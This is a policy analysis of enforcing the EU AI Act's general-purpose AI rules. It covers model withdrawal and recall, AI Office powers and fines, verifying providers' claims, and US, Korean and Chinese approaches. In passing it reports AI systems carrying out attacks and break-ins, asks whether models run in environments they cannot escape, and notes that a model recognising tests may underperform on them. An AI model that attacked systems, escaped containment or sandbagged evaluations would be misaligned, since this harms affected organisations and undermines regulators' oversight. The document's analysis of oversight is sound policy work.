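The Code's deadlines therefore offer little protection against such harms, because a provider that never studies them has no reason to suspect its model, and so no deadline starts. The Code's monitoring methods are more promising, since they include regular discussions with affected people and support for independent research. The AI Office could ask providers of the most widely used models to study these harms and put the results in their Model Reports. There, a provider must explain its evidence and uncertainties but doesn't have to prove what caused any one case.

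### Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model

If a risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the Code's options include tighter licences or usage restrictions, new safeguards, withdrawal and recall. Under the AI Act's definitions for AI systems, withdrawal means stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means getting one back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Regulators can also order such steps.

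For a hosted model, the provider can do both by switching off access. It can also choose a narrower measure, such as removing one tool, returning to an earlier version, or limiting hacking functions to vetted customers. Narrower measures are usually better first steps if they reduce the risk enough, because they leave other customers' products running.

Switching off a model doesn't undo the effects of what it has already produced. Criminals keep any exploits it wrote, and hospitals can't make stolen records secret again. Programs it wrote continue to run, and another company may have trained a model on its outputs. The provider may therefore still need to warn the people affected and help them find flawed code.

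Recalling a model hardly works once its weights are public. The developer can remove the official download, ask other hosting sites to do the same, and change the licence for future versions. But anyone who has a copy can keep running it offline, modify it or pass it on. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99% deleted it, 100 people would still have it, and any of them could publish it again.

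After publishing a model's parameters, the developer can still publish warnings, filters and a safer version, which help users who want to be safe. But since it can't reverse the release, it should require stronger evidence of safety and a larger safety margin beforehand. The Code suggests a staged approach: offering the model first through the developer's own servers and publishing the parameters later, if at all. This lets the developer monitor the model while it can still turn it off, but delays access for researchers and small companies that need to run or modify the model themselves.

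The Code's definition of monitoring is poorly suited to open-weight models. Monitoring ends when the model is no longer available on the market, and a developer could argue that removing the official download meets this condition, even though thousands of copies remain in use. The duty to track serious incidents covers the model's whole lifecycle, but the Commission has not defined when the lifecycle ends.

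### Retirement

Developers withdraw most models because a newer one is better or cheaper to run, not because the old one is dangerous. Customers may still depend on the old model, and its replacement may be better on average but worse at their particular task.

The harm caused by withdrawing a model therefore depends heavily on how much notice users get. The hypothetical bank described earlier needed three weeks to replace the model that screens its payments, but could manage without it for only two hours. With 60 days' notice, it could switch safely. An emergency recall with no notice would stop its payments, so a provider or regulator would have to weigh that harm against the danger of leaving the model running. One compromise would be to cut off new customers and risky functions immediately, but let critical users keep the model for a short period under closer monitoring.

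The Code's safety chapter sets no minimum notice for retiring a model, so customers have to rely on their contracts. Customers that use a model for critical work should negotiate a notice period longer than the time they need to switch. They can keep running an open-weight model after its developer stops supporting it, though they may have to fix its flaws themselves.

Individuals can depend on a model too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users complained, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. Some people had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, an attachment that benchmark scores would not have revealed.

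A provider can retire a model without deleting it. Keeping the parameters usually means continuing to protect them from theft, but investigators may need to rerun the model to explain an incident that comes to light years later. The Code requires providers to keep a model's documentation, but not the model itself. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

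## Checking providers' claims and enforcing the rules

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from its provider, which sets its own risk limits, writes the Model Report and judges whether an incident was serious enough to report. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has had powers to check providers' claims, and the Commission has been able to fine them. By early December, the Office had used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information, with OpenAI and Anthropic over their summer incidents.

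### The powers since August 2026

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself | Article 91 did not yield enough information, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
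| Measures (Article 93) | Ask for compliance steps or new safeguards, or for the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate, and a demand for new safeguards follows an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

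The powers are listed from least to most severe, but the Commission doesn't have to use them in that order. It can fine a provider for giving misleading answers without testing the model. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a provider remains responsible for such answers even if its lawyers submitted them.

The Office begins an evaluation under *Article 92* by consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and can request access through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The type of access matters because the safeguards on the ordinary interface can hide a model's capabilities.

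The Commission's draft of the detailed rules also listed model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to the law firm CMS. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models' security. The security concern is reasonable, since a copy of the weights on a government server would give thieves a second target. Testing on the provider's servers avoids this, but the provider might then see the test questions. The final rules, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, have applied since 10 August. They require the Commission to specify which components the provider must give access to, and how.

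Article 93 lets the Commission ask providers to take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but oddly doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission must evaluate a model before asking for better safeguards against a systemic risk, and that could take months. The article doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission restricts or withdraws a model, but the Commission would struggle to justify such a drastic step without test results.

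A settlement is faster. If a provider offers to add safeguards during talks with the Office, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This could reduce a risk within weeks, but it may leave open whether the provider broke the law.

### What a fine could cost

*Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion therefore faces a maximum fine of €600 million. The €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could have to pay up to 15% of it, five times the share that the larger company risks.

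When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The chance of detection matters as much as the maximum fine. Suppose the €20 billion company could earn an extra €100 million by skipping some tests and releasing a model a month early. If the Commission had a one-in-ten chance of discovering and proving this, the largest fine would cost the company only €60 million on average, so breaking the rule would be profitable. With a one-in-five chance, the average cost would be €120 million, more than the company would gain.

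Losing access to the EU market could cost the company more than a fine. If a fifth of its turnover came from the EU, a ban on all its models would cost it about €11 million in sales a day. After 55 days, the lost sales would exceed the maximum fine. But a ban would also harm hospitals and banks that rely on the models. The threat of a ban is therefore more credible when it applies only to a new model with few customers, or to one dangerous function.

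### The first four months

Before August, the Commission depended on providers' goodwill. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had offered access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to a report carried by the US radio station KFGO. Officials also said both companies had told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public learned of them, according to a report on Euronext's website. This seems to conflict with Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post, although the Commission may have known and not told members of Parliament.

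The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office, and he describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. In the new requests, the Office assumed that providers had already prepared their documentation and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

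The Commission asked some AI providers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described these questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not send them to providers with whom it had already been in close contact.

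The Commission also asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia how they comply with copyright rules (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. This was a sensible place for a small office to start, because spotting a missing summary doesn't take the expertise needed to judge a safety argument.

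According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine only if it also ignores a second one.

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their AI systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen said the same day that the Office's questions about security included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

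According to a report summarised by Uuk, the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In the latest news, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

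A formal case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research and testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. The Hugging Face break-in also took place in July, before the Commission could impose fines, though the duties had applied for almost a year. The Commission would probably have a stronger case over conduct after 2 August, such as a company giving an incomplete answer or leaving a known weakness unrepaired.

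Fifteen weeks from the first requests to a possible investigation is quick for EU law but slow compared with AI development. OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, in the middle of that period.

### Does the AI Office have enough people?

In July, Stan said the AI Office's safety unit, which would use the new powers, had 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, in a parliamentary reply, put the unit at more than 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

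The chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. The unit has about 40% of the staff they considered necessary.

As a rough estimate, suppose an evaluation takes five people 20 working days, or 100 days of work, and the unit can spend a third of its time on evaluations. If each person works 220 days a year, the current staff of 40 could complete about 29 evaluations a year, and a staff of 100 could complete about 73. Either number would be enough to test every leading model. But if the compute threshold eventually covers 300 models, testing each of them once would take about ten years with 40 people and four with 100, so the Office would have to choose which models to test.

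The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute shows how a government can hire such people. The chairs say it sent an in-house team of head-hunters to California, paid technical staff well above normal government salaries, and recruited much faster. The institute attracted experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it has no rules to enforce. However, companies can refuse to let it test their models, whereas refusing the AI Office can lead to a fine. The best arrangement would combine the UK's approach to hiring with the EU's legal powers.

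Independent experts could fill part of the gap, and the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. But the small group of specialists who could do this work also works for AI companies, and an expert who hopes for a contract with a lab may hesitate to criticise it. The Office also needs permanent staff who know enough to direct outside experts and question their results.

The chairs also worried that urgent deadlines left nobody in the Office to follow developments at the frontier, and they proposed a separate foresight unit. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Office presented the Act's advisory forum with a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so at least some of this work is now happening.

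### How to check a provider's claims

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three civil society groups, wrote an open letter to EU leaders in November. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell joined them.

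Training compute is probably the easiest claim to check. The earlier example model used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that:

chips needed = (3.6 × 10^25) ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 11,500

Suppose the provider declared only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold, but invoices from its cloud supplier showed 11,500 chips for 90 days. If the declaration were true, the chips would have run at about 10% of their capacity, which is low enough to need an explanation. The explanation might be innocent, for example if the chips also ran experiments or served customers. A company that owns its data centres is harder to check because no supplier holds matching records, but its electricity bills would limit what it could plausibly claim.

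Test results are harder to verify because they vary by chance. In the hospital example, the provider reported that its model solved 15 of 40 hacking challenges. Suppose the AI Office gives the model 40 new challenges of the same difficulty and it solves 22. That raises the success rate from 37.5% to 55%, above the 50% threshold for the risk tier. But two properly run tests of the same model would differ by at least this much about 11% of the time, so the result wouldn't prove that the provider had understated the danger. With 200 challenges in each test, the same gap in success rates would almost never occur by chance.

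The Office also has to test the same version of the model that the provider used, with the same tools and the same amount of computing power for each answer. Otherwise the provider can attribute any difference in results to the set-up. A repeated test can also share a flaw with the original, since a model that recognises tests may underperform both times.

External auditors can check things that testing a model doesn't reveal, such as whether a company follows its own procedures. Suppose a provider promises that two employees will review every application for advanced hacking functions, but only one does in 5% of cases. An auditor who examines 60 randomly chosen approvals would have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This works only if the auditor chooses the sample from a complete list. It also helps if the company doesn't choose the auditor, because an auditor who depends on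 the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The AI Office could appoint auditors and charge providers for them, though this would probably need new legislation.

Complaints are easy for the Office to collect. Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a complaint tool and a separate reporting channel for downstream providers. A single complaint about a biased recruitment tool is weak evidence about the model inside it, but matching complaints from several unconnected companies would give the Office a specific reason to request documents or test the model. Some complaints will come from competitors with their own motives, so the Office should treat complaints as leads to verify.

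### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Some facts are available only to insiders. If managers reported only the most favourable of five tests, an auditor might never learn about the other four, but the employees who ran them would know.

In 2025 the Code's chairs recommended a dedicated channel for whistleblowers. They wanted it to accept anonymous messages, set response deadlines, explain how whistleblowers may handle trade secrets, and give them the same rights as national reporting channels do. The AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool. The EU's whistleblower directive protects workers from retaliation if they report breaches of the AI Act, but the safety staff of many frontier developers work in California and would depend mainly on American law for protection.

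California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections don't obviously extend to what employees tell a private organisation that tests models.

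That limit could matter in disputes like the one at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

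The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the job was to talk to METR, an outside evaluator, but the company objected to how Korbak did so. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both sides have a plausible case. A developer has to protect information about its models' weaknesses, and an employee with good intentions can still share too much. But an external evaluator learns little if the staff who work with it fear for their jobs, and a vague confidentiality policy lets a company punish criticism while citing security. An independent investigator could help settle the dispute by comparing what the researchers sent to METR with the written policy and checking whether OpenAI had tolerated similar messages from other employees.

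Colleagues may become more cautious, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Companies could reduce this by agreeing with each evaluator in advance which staff may speak to it and what they may share. Regulators could also extend whistleblower protection to reports made in good faith to approved evaluators, with stricter rules for details that would help an attacker.

### Substitutes in the United States

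US federal authorities have no powers over general-purpose models comparable to the AI Office's, so they have turned to older laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026).

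Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

Testimony is a useful tool that Article 91 doesn't clearly provide. An executive who has to answer follow-up questions under oath finds it harder to be vague than a legal department drafting a written reply. The FTC, however, has no safety standard for AI models to apply. It can pursue a company that advertised tests it never ran, but would have a harder case against one that promised nothing and released a dangerous model. In the second case, it would have to show that the practice was unfair, which means weighing the injury to consumers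 against the benefits.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to the Claims Journal article *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

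The suit faces serious obstacles. California's unfair competition law normally requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property, and most of the harm in question hasn't happened yet. A judge may also hesitate to halt an industry under a general business statute. If the suit survives long enough, it could force companies to hand over internal documents even if it eventually fails. But those documents would go to the plaintiffs' lawyers first, and nobody would be responsible for using them to supervise the models.

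Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own published framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Bad publicity would probably deter such a company more, unless the state could prove many violations.

### Signs that enforcement is failing

An absence of fines would be poor evidence of how well the rules are being enforced. It could mean that the AI Office is weak, or that providers correct problems once the Office starts asking questions.

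It would be a warning sign if, by the middle of 2027, the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic had led neither to a case against them nor to an explanation of why it decided against one. Other providers would reasonably conclude that a long written reply is enough. It would also be worrying if the Office had not evaluated any leading model by then, because evaluation is its main way of challenging a provider's safety argument.

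How the Office learns about incidents also matters. Outside researchers, for example, made the takeover of the German wiki public. If, in a typical year, the Office first heard of six out of ten serious incidents from journalists or researchers, providers would be reporting too little. If a company told the Office it had solved a problem and the same failure then happened there again, that would be even stronger evidence.

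It should also raise suspicion if the Office always agrees with providers. If the Office reviewed 50 Model Reports and never found an important mistake, either all 50 were accurate or the reviews were too shallow. The Office could check by having a separate team repeat five of the reviews, chosen at random. If one in five reports contained a serious error, the team would have a 67% chance of selecting at least one of them, or about 90% if it repeated ten reviews.

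Outsiders can't apply most of these tests today because the Commission doesn't routinely publish the necessary numbers. It could fix this by publishing annual counts of requests, evaluations, disputed claims and corrected reports, without naming any company or revealing how a model works.

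## Whether these frameworks can support binding law

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, limit that risk, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It states these duties briefly and leaves most of the detail to the voluntary Code of Practice. Experts still disagree about how to measure the risks, so the duties will work as law only if the Commission can enforce them, and courts can review its decisions, despite that disagreement.

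### What following the Code proves

Under Article 55(2), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Only compliance with such a standard creates a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the law treats the provider as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. The presumption applies only to the duties the standard covers. Some accounts of the Code wrongly say that it gives signatories this presumption.

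Lawmakers confirmed this in July 2026. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

The difference matters in a dispute. Suppose the provider of the hospital model ran every test in the Code but ignored an employee's warning that the model's misuse filters failed in Portuguese. The provider's record under the Code would count in its favour, but the Commission could still find that it had not done enough to limit the risk.

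Signing the Code has practical advantages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories keep the Code's commitments. A provider that hasn't signed may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. It must also explain how its own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, so the Code serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it.

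Signatories can withdraw from the Code of Practice at any time, and a stricter version would not automatically apply to them, because the Commission will invite them to sign each update. Twitter set a precedent when it withdrew from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023, two years before that code became part of the Digital Services Act's formal system. A company that left the Code of Practice would still have all its duties under the AI Act.

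### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies that may never train a systemic-risk model, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how well the safety chapter works.

xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that the copyright provisions are "clearly over-reach". Google signed the code but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

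Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The company argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

No major Chinese developer has signed the Code. Alibaba and DeepSeek are absent, as is Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model. The Act still applies to them if they place a model on the EU market, but the AI Office will know less about how they manage risk.

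### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, lists the general-purpose AI provisions among those that stayed on schedule.

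Because of the delay, a company that uses a model to rank job applicants will not have the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027, although the model's provider already has duties under the Act. If the model is biased, the provider may therefore be the only one of the two that has to document the bias under the Act until then. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to employers.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for supervising systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both conditions. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure, border control and courts.

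This narrows but doesn't close the gap that Carey identified between closely supervised models and less supervised systems, because national authorities remain responsible for supervising a recruitment tool that one company builds on another's model.

Two other changes could weaken oversight. Under recital 32, authorities need the company's agreement to use information obtained under the AI Act to enforce the Digital Services Act, or vice versa. This will make it harder for the two teams that supervise ChatGPT to coordinate. The Omnibus also requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but makes this subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any new posts.

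The Omnibus removed one way to make a voluntary code binding. Previously, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a type of binding decision, and give it "general validity" across the EU. Now it only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It can still set common rules itself if it finds a code inadequate, which gives companies a reason to keep the present Code credible.

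### Is "systemic risk" too vague?

Carey argues that the AI Act "institutionalises" uncertainty. Lawmakers did not know which harms advanced models would cause, so they created a category and left others to fill it in later. Because the category changes as the most advanced models do, a company planning a model for 2028 can't be sure whether the model will fall into it. Carey also thinks that companies will concentrate on risks they can measure, because they mostly decide which risks count.

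A precise rule can fail too, as one of Carey's own examples shows. To protect fish stocks, the EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape. Scientists later questioned the idea because catching only the large fish removes the ones most likely to breed large offspring. The rule was clear, but it may have done harm. A rule that required every AI developer to pass one particular test could also be clear but harmful.

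Many established laws rely on general terms, such as "reasonable care" or a "safe" product, whose meaning courts have worked out over thousands of cases. AI regulators will not have that many cases, because only a few companies train systemic-risk models. The first judgment on Article 55 may be years away.

Specialists disagree about what the Act means. A group of lawyers have started a commentary on its general-purpose AI chapter, and their general editor, Christoph Winter, says many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

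Compliance guides for companies can also be wrong. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), which reviews more than 40 regulatory documents, describes the Code's "trigger points" as legal thresholds of training compute, but providers choose their own trigger points and need not base them on compute. A company that followed this guide might not test its model when it gave the model internet access.

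Carey's claim that the EU delegated the definition of risk to companies is only partly right. Carey wrote while the Code was still in draft. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write it, and they could adopt measures that companies opposed. But providers had their own workshops with the drafters, and each provider still decides which risks to assess beyond the four compulsory ones.

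Carey's article still calls regulation essential. Its criticism is better read as a reason for the Commission to publish how it interprets the Act and to explain each enforcement decision. If the Commission fined a company for breaching a duty that nobody had clarified, the company would have a good argument on appeal. The Commission would be much safer bringing an early case about a missing report or a false answer.

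### Can the law rely on immature tests?

In the Code's recitals, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces them, signatories recognise that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge".

This is a serious problem for some duties but hardly affects others. The table lists six duties, roughly in order from easiest to hardest to enforce.

| Duty | What the regulator has to show | Main difficulty |
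|---|---|---|
| Give notice of a large training run | How much compute the provider used, and when | Some companies own their data centres, so no supplier has matching records |
| Report a serious incident on time | What the provider knew, and when | The meaning of "serious" |
| Follow a published framework | A difference between the promise and the conduct | Vague promises |
| Protect a model from theft | Weak security for the attackers it should expect | Inspectors need access |
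| Use state-of-the-art tests | That better tests were available | Experts may disagree |
| Keep systemic risk acceptable | That the risk was too high | Nobody has agreed on a measure or a limit |

Courts already know how to handle the evidence that the first four duties need, such as invoices, emails and security logs. The immature science is therefore a good argument against a numerical limit on systemic risk, but a poor one against notification, reporting and security duties. It may even support those duties, because a regulator that can't predict harm well needs to hear about it quickly.

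British workplace safety law shows how a government can enforce a general duty without putting all the detail in a statute. Since 1974, employers have had to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator issues approved codes of practice, which it can update more easily than Parliament can amend the law. If prosecutors show that an employer ignored a relevant part of a code, the employer must prove that it met its duty in another way.

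In 1974, 651 employees died in workplace accidents in Great Britain, compared with fewer than 150 workers a year recently. Part of this fall is due to the decline of mining and heavy industry rather than to the law. But courts have applied the general duty for half a century without finding it too vague to use.

The comparison is limited because British inspectors see many accidents every year and can learn which precautions work, while AI regulators have seen only a handful of serious incidents. The British codes also cover every employer, without requiring any of them to sign up.

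### Do the rules age too quickly?

The AI Act was already somewhat out of date when it entered into force. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes a product whose boundaries and risks stay fairly stable once it is in use. An agent, however, can choose its own steps, use new tools and behave differently in each setting.

In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. A later version with improved models and oversight tools did much better at Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A single test before release would not have predicted both results.

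Gardhouse and colleagues see this as a weakness of the Act, but their comparison also shows that a general duty combined with a code can adapt better than a statute alone. They find that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the Code, which experts finished a year later, requires extensive measures against misuse.

The Code will adapt only if someone updates it. The Commission has promised to review it at least every two years, and the chairs who drafted the safety chapter also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. Two years is a long time in this field. Between the Code's publication in July 2025 and December 2026, AI agents went from losing money on vending machines to breaking into well-defended companies.

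### Have voluntary promises been enough?

The case for binding law depends partly on how well companies have kept unenforceable promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting their parameters. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments.

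The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model parameters, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study counted only what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security could score zero. The results are therefore better evidence that outsiders couldn't check the companies' promises than that the companies broke them, although being unable to check is nearly as bad for public policy.

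Other promises had clearer outcomes. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies began pledging to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Twenty eventually made the pledge, but by late 2025 METR counted only 12 published frameworks. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

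Companies sometimes keep promises that put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development under its own policy, although no law set the threshold it applied. But the public can't know in advance which promises companies will keep when they are competing closely with a rival.

Competition also gives careful companies a reason to want binding rules. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a lab €100 million if its rival released a model in the meantime, but only €10 million if both waited. Each lab might accept losing €10 million for the sake of safety, yet refuse to risk losing €100 million. Under a voluntary agreement, neither lab can be sure the other will wait, but a law with a large enough fine can give both that assurance.

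This works only if the law covers all serious competitors. If a third lab could sell the same service from a country without such rules, the first two would still lose customers.

### Does the first regulator pay too much?

The EU has reason to worry about acting alone. According to Uuk's summary, the *New York Times* described the AI Act as a "cautionary tale" in September 2026 and reported that the Commission had not decided whether to strengthen its rules and feared the economic and political consequences if other countries did not follow. The Trump administration has criticised the Code.

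Companies can also keep products out of Europe. Meta's licences for some Llama models barred companies based in the EU from using the versions that handle images. This shows that a threat to withhold products is credible, but not how burdensome the AI Act is, because Meta mainly blamed uncertainty over European data protection law.

The disadvantage for European companies is smaller than critics often suggest, because the Act covers every provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. Mistral and OpenAI, for example, have the same duties there. But an American company that finds the rules too expensive can give up its European customers and keep its home market, which a European company can't do. European businesses may also get new models later than their competitors.

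A provider that already publishes a safety framework for California will find part of what the EU requires familiar. Each new jurisdiction that adopts similar duties therefore adds less work, which is a good reason to use the same definitions and report formats where possible.

### From voluntary practice to binding rules

In the EU, the Code is meant to serve until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission had not even requested such a standard when the Code took effect in August 2025. The standards for high-risk systems were late, which helped cause the Omnibus delay and suggests that this one will also be slow to arrive. A standard would give companies more certainty than the Code, but it would be harder to change. Publishing one too early could keep today's weak tests in use for years.

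American states have moved faster by turning company practice into law. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and other labs followed. California's legislature passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow such a policy. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

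Copying company practice made SB 53 easier to pass and to obey. It also set a low minimum standard, because developers can still choose their own risk limits and loosen them later.

### Will federal law override the states?

President Trump's administration opposes separate state rules for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such rules from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to replace them.

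An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Their victory probably makes it harder to pass a law that only removes state rules. A compromise that replaces them with federal duties is still possible, and could be an improvement if those duties were at least as strong.

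For now, federal oversight depends mostly on companies' agreement. In June, Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for a voluntary government review, and that the White House was pressing Meta to join. In September, technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

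A government review can give officials information about a model before the public uses it. But a company that dislikes the result can leave the programme, and courts cannot enforce a moral obligation. The mixed record of the 2023 commitments gives little reason to expect the new accord to do better unless the companies also agree to outside checks.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the government.

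The maximum fine under South Korea's law is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a large developer would hardly notice, and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The law may still matter because it lets officials demand information and order changes, but it is too early to tell whether a duty like this works when tested.

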